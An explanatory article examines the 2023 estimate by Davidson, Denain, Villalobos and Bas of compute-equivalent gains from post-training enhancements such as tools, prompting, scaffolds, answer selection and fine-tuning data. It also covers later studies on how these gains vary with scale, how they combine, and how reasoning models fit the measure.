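# Compute-equivalent gains from post-training enhancements: the 2023 estimate by Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas

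## What is the compute-equivalent gain, and how did the paper calculate it?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, a first stage in which it learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Researchers measure the size of this stage in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) the computers perform. Pre-training once took 90–99% of the compute used to train a model, according to the research institute Epoch AI, though other stages now use a good deal too. Models improve at a fairly regular rate as compute increases, and a scaling law is a fitted curve that relates their performance to compute. Performance can mean the model's error in predicting text or its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

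Developers also improve models after pre-training, for example by teaching them to search the web, showing them worked examples, or letting them attempt a problem a hundred times and keeping the best answer. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to quantify the gains from such techniques. Tom Davidson worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Jean-Stanislas Denain at UC Berkeley, Pablo Villalobos at Epoch and Guillem Bas at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. They argued that earlier studies had tracked the growth of compute, the supply of data and the improvement of pre-training algorithms, but had paid little attention to improvements made after pre-training. Forecasts based only on those three inputs miss progress from improving existing models.

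The four authors call these techniques post-training enhancements and sort them into five types, which overlap somewhat:

- Tools: teaching a model to use outside software. WebGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that looks things up in a web browser.
- Prompting: changing the text that goes into the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the model then reasons in steps too.
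- Scaffolding: wrapping the model in a program that structures its reasoning and passes information between copies of it. AutoGPT has GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, rank them, store them and work through them.
- Solution choice: generating many candidate answers and picking one. Majority voting submits the most common answer.
- Data: producing more or better material for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on far less text. The builders of Minerva, a mathematics model, fine-tuned on scientific papers after fixing a cleaning procedure that had been stripping out the mathematical notation.

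### The definition

Suppose one technique adds 10 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark and another cuts perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10%. Nobody can tell from those figures which improvement is larger. Two accuracy scores are hardly easier to compare, since five points on one test may take far more ability than five points on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert every improvement into training compute, which tracks general capability closely enough to serve as a currency. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, comes out of four steps:

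1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C' that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C'/C.

If a plain model would need five times the compute to match the enhanced one, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. The definition assumes compute-optimal training, meaning that the developer chose the model size and amount of training text that give the best score for the budget. Otherwise the model used more compute than its score required, and the ratio reflects that inefficiency as well as the effect of the technique. Hilton, Tang and Schulman had earlier used a similar idea in reinforcement learning, defining a model's "intrinsic performance" as the least training compute that would reach the same result.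 The CEG is the ratio of two such quantities.

Each compute-equivalent gain is measured on a single benchmark. A calculator that gives a model a gain of 5 on arithmetic is worth much less than a fivefold increase in pre-training compute, because extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, not just arithmetic.

### Three ways to estimate it

Step 3 is the difficult step, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and the published literature rarely contains a plain model of exactly the right size. Their appendix describes three ways around this.

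The simplest method gives a lower bound. If a small enhanced model outscores a larger plain one, the plain model would have needed more training compute to catch up, so the CEG is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's. If the enhanced model scores lower, but by a small amount compared with the usual effect of scaling, the same ratio is a rough point estimate. Where there are results for plain models of several sizes, one can instead fit a scaling law P = f(C) to them and find the compute at which a plain model would match the enhanced model's score. Dividing that by the enhanced model's training compute gives an estimate of the CEG.

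Toolformer is an example of a gain estimated as a lower bound. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to decide when to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system or a calendar, and how to use the results. GPT-J's original training took roughly 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20.7 times as much. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so Davidson and colleagues report a gain above 20.

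That is a true lower bound only if GPT-3 is a fair substitute for a scaled-up GPT-J, although the two differ in architecture and training data. GPT-3 would also have to be compute-optimal, but it was trained on too few tokens (words or pieces of words). It was trained on 300 billion, while a rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues use elsewhere, tokens ≈ 2√FLOP, gives about 1.1 trillion for its training compute. A better-trained plain model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, which would lower the bound. The result also depends heavily on the task. Toolformer's gain was above 7 on question answering, measured against a different large model, but there was no significant gain in translation, even though Toolformer could use a translation tool.

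Another reason such bounds are coarse is that models come in only a few sizes. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and were all trained on the same amount of text, so testing a technique on them can only give a lower bound of roughly 8, 9 or 67 on the gain.

The interpolation example concerns a verifier, a second model that rates candidate solutions to a mathematics problem so the system can submit the best one. Developers had trained verifiers on whether the final answer was correct, which rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues instead trained them on whether each reasoning step was correct. Davidson and colleagues estimated the improvement at about 8 percentage points. They also noted that, for verifiers trained on final answers, a roughly 200-fold increase in pre-training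 compute coincided with a 20-point rise, from 52% to 72%. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point improvement corresponds to 8/20 of that increase on a logarithmic scale, so the compute-equivalent gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

This estimate rests on a straight line through two points, although the method should use plain models at three or more scales, according to the paper's appendix. It also assumes that the whole 20-point rise came from compute, but the large and small models were trained differently. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, human labellers judged the steps for the large models, while a large model supervised the training of the small ones. If 5 of the 20 points came from differences like that, the gain would be 200^(8/15), or about 17. The paper's figure of "about 8" is best read as roughly ten.

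Where a study offered several usable pairs of models for one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues kept the highest gain. This is sound if the true gain is a single fixed number, since the highest of several valid lower bounds is the most informative. If the gain changes with model size, each pair measures a different gain, and the rule selects the most favorable one. They allowed four exceptions. They used the strongest plain baseline when there was a choice, which lowers the gain. They discarded pairs that combined several enhancements when they were studying only one. When fine-tuning sets differed in size, they used the largest, and when a change of settings didn't affect the result, they simply picked one. They excluded benchmarks of fairness, alignment or safety, and tests graded by a language model.

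### What an enhancement costs

For each gain, the paper also reports a one-time cost and an inference cost, both measured in compute. The one-time cost is the compute needed to add the enhancement to the model, as a fraction of pre-training compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of GPT-J's pre-training compute. The inference cost is the compute used for each answer, as a multiple of the amount used without the enhancement. Generating 100 solutions and having a verifier rate each one multiplies it by about 200. A company serving millions of users will care mostly about the inference cost, while someone who wants to demonstrate a capability once will care mostly about the one-time cost, since a single run takes little compute even at 200 times the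 usual amount.

Neither figure includes engineers' time, the price of hardware or the extra wait for an answer. Human labour can be the largest omission. Fine-tuning the step-by-step verifier took about 0.001% of pre-training compute by the paper's estimate, but the training data contained 800,000 labelled reasoning steps. If each label took five seconds, the labelling took more than 1,100 hours.

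### Where the metric breaks down

Some enhancements, usually including chain-of-thought prompting, help large models more than small ones. Davidson and colleagues calculate each gain at the scale of the original experiment and decline to extrapolate, but they point out that the definition becomes ambiguous when the gain varies with scale. Instead of measuring the extra compute a plain model needs to match the enhanced model's score, one could equally measure the compute an enhanced model saves while matching the plain model's score. Both definitions take the ratio of the compute the two models need to reach the same score, but the first uses the enhanced model's score and the second uses the plain model's lower score, so the answers differ if the gain varies between them.

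Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, deal with this by replacing the single number with a function, f(C), the gain at compute C. They use the "compute saved" reading, in which the better method needs only C/f(C) to match what the older one achieves with C. They applied the function to pre-training, comparing the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. For small models of each kind, they measured loss, the error in predicting text, and subtracted an estimate of the part that no model can remove. The remainder fell with compute as 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for Transformers.

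Because the second exponent is steeper, the gap widens as compute grows. At a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOP, the two definitions give different gains for the same invention. An LSTM would need about 37 times that budget to match the Transformer, which is a gain of about 37, while a Transformer could match the LSTM with about a fourteenth of the budget, which is a gain of about 14.

Gundlach and colleagues found a Transformer advantage of 7.9 times at an easy loss target, 29 times at a harder one, and about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the gain from moving from LSTMs to early Transformers is 352 times. All the changes they studied give a combined gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from two changes whose gains depend on scale: the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of text. These totals are very uncertain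 because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the results are sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. Shifting that gap by 25% changes the 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, even when the curve is fixed to pass through a measured point. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is much stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023.

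When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token. The series' gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

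Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern among Transformers in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They added layers to a model partway through training. Its multiplier over a standard Transformer was 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. They state the multiplier at a given loss, so it is clear which of the two definitions they use.

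All of this evidence is about pre-training. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, used the CEG to separate advances that need large compute from those that work at any scale, but left out fine-tuning and techniques applied when a model answers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, reports no clean function relating compute to gain for post-training methods. Most of the techniques in the 2023 survey therefore still have only one CEG estimate, made at a single scale.

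The CEG is also unreliable when extra compute barely helps. Suppose a plain model gains s points for each tenfold increase in compute, and an enhancement adds 10 points. The CEG is then 10^(10/s), which is 10 when s = 10, 100 when s = 5, and ten billion when s = 1. A huge CEG may therefore mean only that scores on the benchmark improve little with scale. If a larger plain model does worse than a smaller one, s is negative, and the CEG falls below 1 even when the enhancement raises the score. This happened on one mathematics dataset, where Davidson and colleagues obtained a CEG of 0.05 for chain-of-thought prompting, which they rightly call meaningless.

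Some tasks have no baseline because a language model cannot do them without a scaffold. For example, Voyager is a scaffold that plays the video game Minecraft by writing code for its actions and saving what works in a library. A language model cannot play on its own, so no amount of pre-training compute would match the scaffold. For this reason, the paper gives no CEG for many scaffolds and suggests comparing one agent with another instead. The evaluation group METR (2026) describes the same limit for money spent while a model is working. The spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score.

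An alternative is to measure gains in a unit other than compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, and the expected score is an S-shaped function of the difference between them. The fit does not use training compute, so a benchmark on which scaling improves scores only slightly cannot inflate the result in the same way. However, the method assumes that one number captures what a model can do, which is a poor fit for narrow enhancements such as a calculator or a mathematics verifier. It also requires results on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues excluded every model with results on three or fewer, and many enhancements have been tested on no more than that.

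## How large were the gains, what did they cost, and which figures hold up?

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved a benchmark score more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues' web summary, published with Epoch, gives the gain as "5 to 20x" under its title but as 5 to 30 times in its text. It also gives the highest inference compute as about 100 times the usual amount, while the paper lists one technique at 200 times.

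In the table of the paper's main estimates below, ">" marks a lower bound.

| Technique | Benchmark | CEG | One-time cost (share of pre-training) | Inference cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics, dates | >20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | Long-form questions | >13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval (RETRO) | Predicting Wikipedia text | >43 | <3.3% | <1.1 |
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE (language tasks) | >26 | 0 | 5 to 50 |
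| Chain of thought | Several | >9 | 0 | 10 |
| LATS agent | HumanEval (programming) | >10 | 0 | 80 |
| Verifier | School mathematics | >26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Step-by-step verifier | Harder mathematics | 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
| AlphaCode techniques | Competitive programming | 6 | 0.45% | <2 |
| Minerva, fine-tuning only | Easier / harder science and mathematics | 5 / >67 | 10% | 1 |
| Minerva with majority voting | Easier / harder science and mathematics | >6 / >2,000 | 10% | >16 / >64 |
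| Orca | Many | 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Self-generated puzzles | Programming | >22 | 0.04% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Human preference / some language tasks | >3,900 / >130 | 0.31% | 1 |

### Tools and retrieval

The 13 for WebGPT measures the value of more training demonstrations, not of access to a web browser. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on recorded demonstrations of people answering questions with a browser. In a comparison where every model had the browser, using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than enlarging the model from 13 to 175 billion parameters, a factor of about 13.

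WebGPT can be compared with plain GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Adding WebGPT to a 760-million-parameter model improved results more than moving to the 175-billion-parameter model, which gives a compute-equivalent gain above 220. But that version of WebGPT also generated several answers and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained to predict human ratings, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the browser.

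RETRO searches a database for passages that resemble the text it is processing and uses them to predict what comes next. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, a RETRO model with 172 million parameters beat a plain model with 7.5 billion, which gives the gain of 43. On C4, a collection of web pages, the gain was 8 or 17 depending on the size of the model, and on two other datasets there was almost none. Lifland, Becker and Campos point out in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that the training corpus contained text very similar to the WikiText-103 test. Their rough guess for the gain on an average task is 2.

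Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, ran a controlled experiment of the kind the 2023 survey lacked. They trained five models of one design, from 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, and let each look up passages in its own pre-training datasets. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the models without retrieval on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and used it to estimate how much compute a model without retrieval would need to match each model with it. On average, it would need 4.86 times as much. The multiple was 5.28 for the smallest model and 7.17 for the next, then fell steadily to 2.88 for the largest, which used a little over twice GPT-3's training compute. About 14% of MMLU appeared in the datasets, but removing passages that overlapped with the questions barely changed the result.

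The subject mattered less than one might expect for a method that looks things up. The average gain was 6.16 on science and mathematics questions and 2.52 on humanities questions.

Fang and colleagues also applied the curve to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Retrieval with a reranker, a second model that sorts the passages by relevance, raised its MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 77.7%, a compute-equivalent gain of 3.56. Majority voting alone gave a gain of 2.10. Together they gave 8.14, slightly more than the product of the two. Varying the passages from one attempt to the next raised the total to 11.10. Fang and colleagues argue that these estimates are, if anything, too low, because the curve comes from models trained on far less text per parameter than Llama.

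### Prompting

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before the question. On SuperGLUE, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter version without them, a compute-equivalent gain above 26. On two question-answering sets, the gain calculated the same way was about 2.

The main estimate for chain of thought comes from Google's PaLM models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, including worked reasoning in the prompt helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters would have. This is a compute-equivalent gain of about 9. On an artificial task that involves joining letters from words, the gain was more than 67. The answers become up to ten times longer, which accounts for the extra compute used at inference.

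Davidson and colleagues give evidence in Appendix B that this estimate is too high. The largest PaLM model had too little training text for its size, which makes scaling look less effective and chain of thought more effective by comparison. They repeated the calculation with newer models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, which were probably less undertrained. On seven of eight datasets, the gains fell to between 1.2 (on MMLU) and 2 (on HellaSwag, a test of common sense).

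The meaningless 0.05 came from the eighth dataset, AQuA. It is the only mathematical dataset of the eight, and chain of thought raised the larger model's score on it by more than 10 percentage points. Appendix B therefore has no usable estimate for mathematics, the field in which chain of thought works best. The appendix is good evidence that a gain of 9 doesn't extend to general knowledge or common sense, but weak evidence against the gain of 9 on GSM8K. The paper's summary table still lists "> 9 on many benchmarks".

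Later work supports this division between subjects. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found large benefits from chain of thought mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, answering directly was almost as accurate unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. In the accuracy table of *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), Gemma 2 9B rises from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic problems with chain of thought, but slips from 89.8% to 88.6% on social questions.

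Newer models often reason in steps without any prompt. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, went back to GSM8K with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- Mathstral, a mathematics specialist, scored 83.8% on the bare question and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset.
- Qwen2.5 went from 88.6% to 87.6% at best.
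- Llama 3.1, the least specialised, rose from 67.3% to 80.3%.

Telling the models to think step by step, without worked examples, helped all three, by 14 points for Llama but only about 2 for Mathstral and Qwen. Cheng, Pan and colleagues likewise found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) that adding worked examples to this instruction didn't improve results for the Qwen2.5 family. The instruction is still somewhat useful for strong models that don't reason at length by default. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science, GPT-4.1 gained the most from it of ten such models, but its answers became considerably more expensive.

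There is little evidence on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, tested seven small ones on six mathematics sets and found that chain-of-thought prompts improved accuracy in 72% of cases. But their baselines look wrong. With a plain prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 10% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while the 8-billion-parameter model solved 36.7%. On another mathematics set, many plain-prompt responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. The prompts may mostly have fixed a set-up in which the models weren't reasoning properly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, whose baseline looks more plausible, both kinds of chain-of-thought prompt lowered the scores on the two competition sets.

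### Scaffolds

LATS is the only agent with a CEG in the paper's summary table. It treats a task as a tree of possible actions, tries several branches, and uses test results and the model's own criticism to decide which to follow. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot prompting. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates put GPT-4's at ten times GPT-3.5's, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 10. They list Orca and Toolformer as their only comparisons between different model families, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably also differ in more than compute, which would make LATS a third such comparison.

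The amount of inference compute LATS uses is also uncertain. With five branches at each of eight levels and two model calls per branch, it would use 80 times the usual amount, but Lifland and colleagues estimate about 160 times. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 on the same test, and treating that gap as a tenfold difference in compute gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. This estimate rests on two data points, and the paper's summary table omits it.

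Most other agents have no figure because, like Voyager, they do things a plain language model can't attempt. One plans chemical syntheses and sends instructions to a laboratory robot. Other scaffolds have no figure because there was too little data. Parsel, which splits a program into small functions and searches for versions that work together, solved 25.5% of a set of programming problems, while earlier systems solved at most 14.5%. Tree of Thoughts searches over partial solutions and uses about 100 times the usual inference compute. The published results for these two scaffolds can't be converted into an equivalent increase in training compute.

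Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether a model can learn to do what a scaffold does. They recorded a scaffolded model at work and trained a second model, the student, on the recordings. In their largest experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempted competition mathematics, with its calls arranged in a tree. In the lowest calls the model proposed solutions, and in each higher call it wrote a new solution from those beneath. With 85 calls, accuracy reached 43.6%, up from about 31% for a single attempt. A student of the same size, answering in one pass, levelled off near 36%. Training more of its weights made little difference, but a 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap.

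Gai and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Suppose the task is to decide whether a route leads from one point of a network to another. A scaffold can keep a list of the points it has reached and use each call to the model for a trivial lookup of whether one point links directly to another. This settles the question in at most N² calls for N points. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this in a single call for every network, even with a short chain of thought (one that grows only with the logarithm of the input). The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture that circuits of constant depth cannot solve every problem that a nondeterministic search can solve with very little memory.

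This gives some support to using the compute-equivalent gain to measure scaffolds. In their smaller experiments, students also caught up with the scaffold as they grew, so a larger model can replace a scaffold on problems of a given size. Longer reasoning can replace one too. On arithmetic problems that took 20 steps, a model that had learned to write out 19 of them matched the scaffold. But the theorem rules out replacing the scaffold with a model of fixed depth that answers with little or no reasoning as the problems grow without limit. Nor can a compute-equivalent gain be calculated from the 4-billion-parameter student, because it had learned from the scaffold's recordings and was no longer a plain model.

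The benefit also depends on how good the model already is. Gai and colleagues used the same kind of tree with QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained intensively on Olympiad proofs. They found no clear gain from trees of up to seven calls, only from a much larger one.

### Choosing among many answers

A GPT-3 model of about 6 billion parameters, using a verifier to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions to a word problem, beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had only learned to write solutions, a compute-equivalent gain above 26. But the verifier method multiplies the small model's inference compute by 200, while one answer from the large model takes only about 26 times the compute of one from the small model alone. The small model with a verifier therefore takes less compute to train but about eight times as much per answer. At 200 tokens an answer, the extra inference compute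 would cancel the saving in training compute after some 600 million answers.

AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generates thousands of programs for each problem and submits ten. A version with 300 million parameters and six added techniques solved 7.5% of the problems, compared with 6.7% for a billion-parameter version without them. The larger model took about 6 times as much compute to train (the figure appears as 5 in one place in the text).

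The paper's summary table describes these as six techniques for choosing which programs to submit, but five of them change the fine-tuning. Only the sixth chooses among programs, by grouping those that behave alike and submitting one from each large group. In the billion-parameter model, it lowered the score from 12.4% to 12.2%, while two of the fine-tuning changes produced most of the improvement. Taking more samples produced a much larger gain. With all six techniques in place, the small model with a million samples per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand, a compute-equivalent gain above 100 for a thousandfold increase in sampling.

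### Better fine-tuning data

Minerva is a fine-tuned PaLM. Its smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, beat the plain 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the two hardest benchmarks, which supports a gain above 67. To get exact figures, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. This gave a gain of 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 1,200,000 on the same benchmark with majority voting. They call some of the results implausibly high. The plain PaLM models span only a factor of 67 in compute, so any figure above that requires extrapolating to models larger than Google had trained.

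The same method gave modest, believable gains on the two easier benchmarks, about 5 from fine-tuning, and 6 and 12 with majority voting. The paper's discussion section gives a combined gain of 30 on science benchmarks but doesn't derive it. The 6 and 12 are better numbers because the paper explains where they come from. Minerva's fine-tuning used the most compute of any in the survey, about 10% of the amount used for pre-training.

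Orca learned from detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and roughly matched ChatGPT with 13 billion parameters. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute ChatGPT's training had used, so Davidson and colleagues estimated it at 4 to 24 times Orca's and used the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 10. The method needs a stronger model as a teacher, so it can't advance the best existing models, and the one-time compute overhead of 2.5% doesn't include training the teacher.

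A model can generate its own programming training data without a stronger teacher. It writes puzzles and solutions, a computer runs the solutions, and the model trains on those that work. This improved the smallest model tested more than making it 22 times as large would have, but the baseline had no fine-tuning for programming, so the comparison overstates the method's gain. In a separate experiment that isolated the effect of checking solutions, fine-tuning raised a model's score from 7.5% to 21.5% with unchecked solutions and to 38.2% with checked ones.

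The largest figure in the summary table, 3,900 for InstructGPT, is also one of the weakest. InstructGPT is GPT-3 trained further, first on human examples of following instructions and then by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. The paper equates the first stage with more than a 30-fold increase in model size and the second with more than a 130-fold increase, and multiplies them to get 3,900. A footnote to the same passage instead gives 4 × 130 = 520. Either product implies a model far larger than the largest GPT-3, and both are based on how often human judges prefer the answers, which is what the second stage trains for. On TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests, which InstructGPT wasn't directly trained for, the version with 1.3 billion parameters beat plain GPT-3 with 175 billion, a gain of more than 130-fold. InstructGPT showed no gain on many other language benchmarks.

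### Benchmark selection and the overall estimate

All of these estimates are based on results published by the techniques' inventors, with one paper per technique apart from the second look at chain of thought. Davidson and colleagues warn that inventors may choose benchmarks on which their method does best. Inventors are also more likely to report a comparison with a larger plain model when their method beats that model, and a CEG cannot be calculated without such a comparison.

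Weak baselines have a similar effect. Pushkin and colleagues argue that researchers now understate what the plain model can do, and overstate the improvement, by measuring new methods against few-shot chain of thought. The grading method can also distort a baseline. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when answers were graded using the dataset's own answer format and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt was used to get the final number.

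Davidson and colleagues nevertheless trust the estimates in aggregate, and conclude that enhancements can cheaply match one or two orders of magnitude of extra pre-training. Averaging reduces independent errors, but it doesn't remove the upward bias that benchmark selection gives nearly every estimate. The effects tend to be smaller when other researchers choose the tests. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports an attempt to replicate the benefit of chain of thought. With all models pooled, the largest gain on any benchmark was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant. The controlled retrieval study found a gain of about 5 points on a broad exam, compared with 43 on the most favorable dataset in the 2023 survey.

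Some errors understate the gains instead. Many of the figures are lower bounds because the comparison stops at the largest available model without the enhancement, so the verifier's true gain on school mathematics could be well above 26. Selection matters most when applying a figure to a different task. Gains above 20 are credible for several techniques on the tasks they suit, but the better-supported range for a single technique on a broad test is roughly 1 to 5.

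## Do the gains add up over time, and what do they imply for the speed of AI progress?

Davidson and colleagues predicted that cheap techniques would keep improving existing models, but they did not estimate takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They thought some techniques might be one-time gains, since there may not be a much better way to pick an answer than majority voting or a good verifier. Others had obvious room to improve, since models could learn more tools and better models could write better fine-tuning data. Larger models also tended to benefit more, so a technique that fails on one generation might work on the next.

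Davidson et al. suspected diminishing returns when several techniques are used for the same task, because multiplying the gains would soon give absurdly high totals. The highest gains in their survey come from combinations, such as Minerva's fine-tuning with majority voting, but those are among the figures they trusted least. They left estimating the yearly rate of improvement to future research.

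### An attempt at a yearly rate

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to find that rate for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk. They wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as others added new techniques to it. A model that is safe when released could be less safe two years later, with no change to its pre-training.

Lifland and colleagues began by discounting each gain to an "average task". They picked out five main types of benchmark (mathematics, programming, question answering, common sense and mixed collections) and counted a gain that helps with only one type at about a fifth of its size. They put WebGPT's gain at 20 on question answering and thought it useful somewhat beyond that, so they counted it as 20 × 2/5 = 8. This is generous because compute-equivalent gains multiply. A gain of 20 on two types of task and none on the other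 three averages 20^(2/5), or about 3.3. They kept the full gain of 26 for few-shot prompting, although of their other test results for it, six were between 1 and 2 and two were above 200.

Next they combined the techniques within each category, reducing the gain from any technique that overlapped with earlier ones. Toolformer's gain, for example, counted as 7^0.3 because it does much the same job as WebGPT. Finally they combined the five categories. The largest total counts in full, the next largest is raised to the power 0.6, the one after that to 0.6^2, and so on. The table applies this rule to their totals for October 2023.

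| Category | Total gain | Exponent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Solution choice | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives about 45,000. Without the exponents, the product would be about 860 million. The 0.6 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. With the same five totals, 0.3 gives about 1,200 and 0.8 gives about 2.4 million.

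The largest total also looks too high. In Lifland and colleagues' table, the running total for data jumps from 30 to 134 at an entry that they say adds nothing to the earlier ones. Under their own rules, the data total should end at about 38 instead of 169, which would lower the overall total to about 19,000.

The inference compute needed to combine enhancements is a further problem. Davidson et al. define an enhancement as multiplying inference compute by no more than 100, but their list includes a verifier that multiplies it by 200 and the LATS agent, which multiplies it by about 160. Using both with chain of thought, which multiplies it by 10, could multiply the compute for an answer by 320,000.

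Lifland and colleagues fitted a line to these totals over time and got a slope of one order of magnitude, or tenfold, a year. Replacing the 0.6 with other defensible values gave 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly 4 to 40 times, a year. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Developers were spending more compute on enhancements each year, which inflates the trend, but the trend also omits techniques that nobody could quantify. They expected such errors to roughly cancel, but offered no measurement to support that.

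Davidson et al. advised tracking raw performance instead of converting gains into compute for most purposes, especially over long periods. The conversion works poorly for tasks on which scaling barely helps. Over several orders of magnitude, it also becomes unclear what the comparison model is, because nobody would train a model with 10,000 times the compute and change nothing else about the method.

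There is little direct evidence on how gains combine, and some of it is doubtful. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged by results on the question set HotpotQA, where they calculated gains of about 400 for LATS, 4 for an earlier agent, ReAct, and 1,850 for the two together, slightly more than the product. But Davidson and colleagues took the 39-point difference behind the 400 to be LATS's lead over ReAct. If they read it correctly, adding ReAct's own improvement automatically produces the larger figure, and the comparison does not test whether separate gains multiply. The retrieval study by Fang and colleagues is better evidence, because the gains from retrieval and majority voting did multiply there. But retrieval and majority voting are very different techniques, and the gains from two verifiers or two agent designs would probably overlap much more.

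### Reasoning models and the rising cost of post-training

The largest change to post-training came after the 2023 survey. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which it trained largely by reinforcement learning. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain by fitting an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

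Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain for other models and two mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Many gains in the 2023 survey were at least that large. But reasoning training helped far more widely. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, though most of the benchmarks it examined have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on those.

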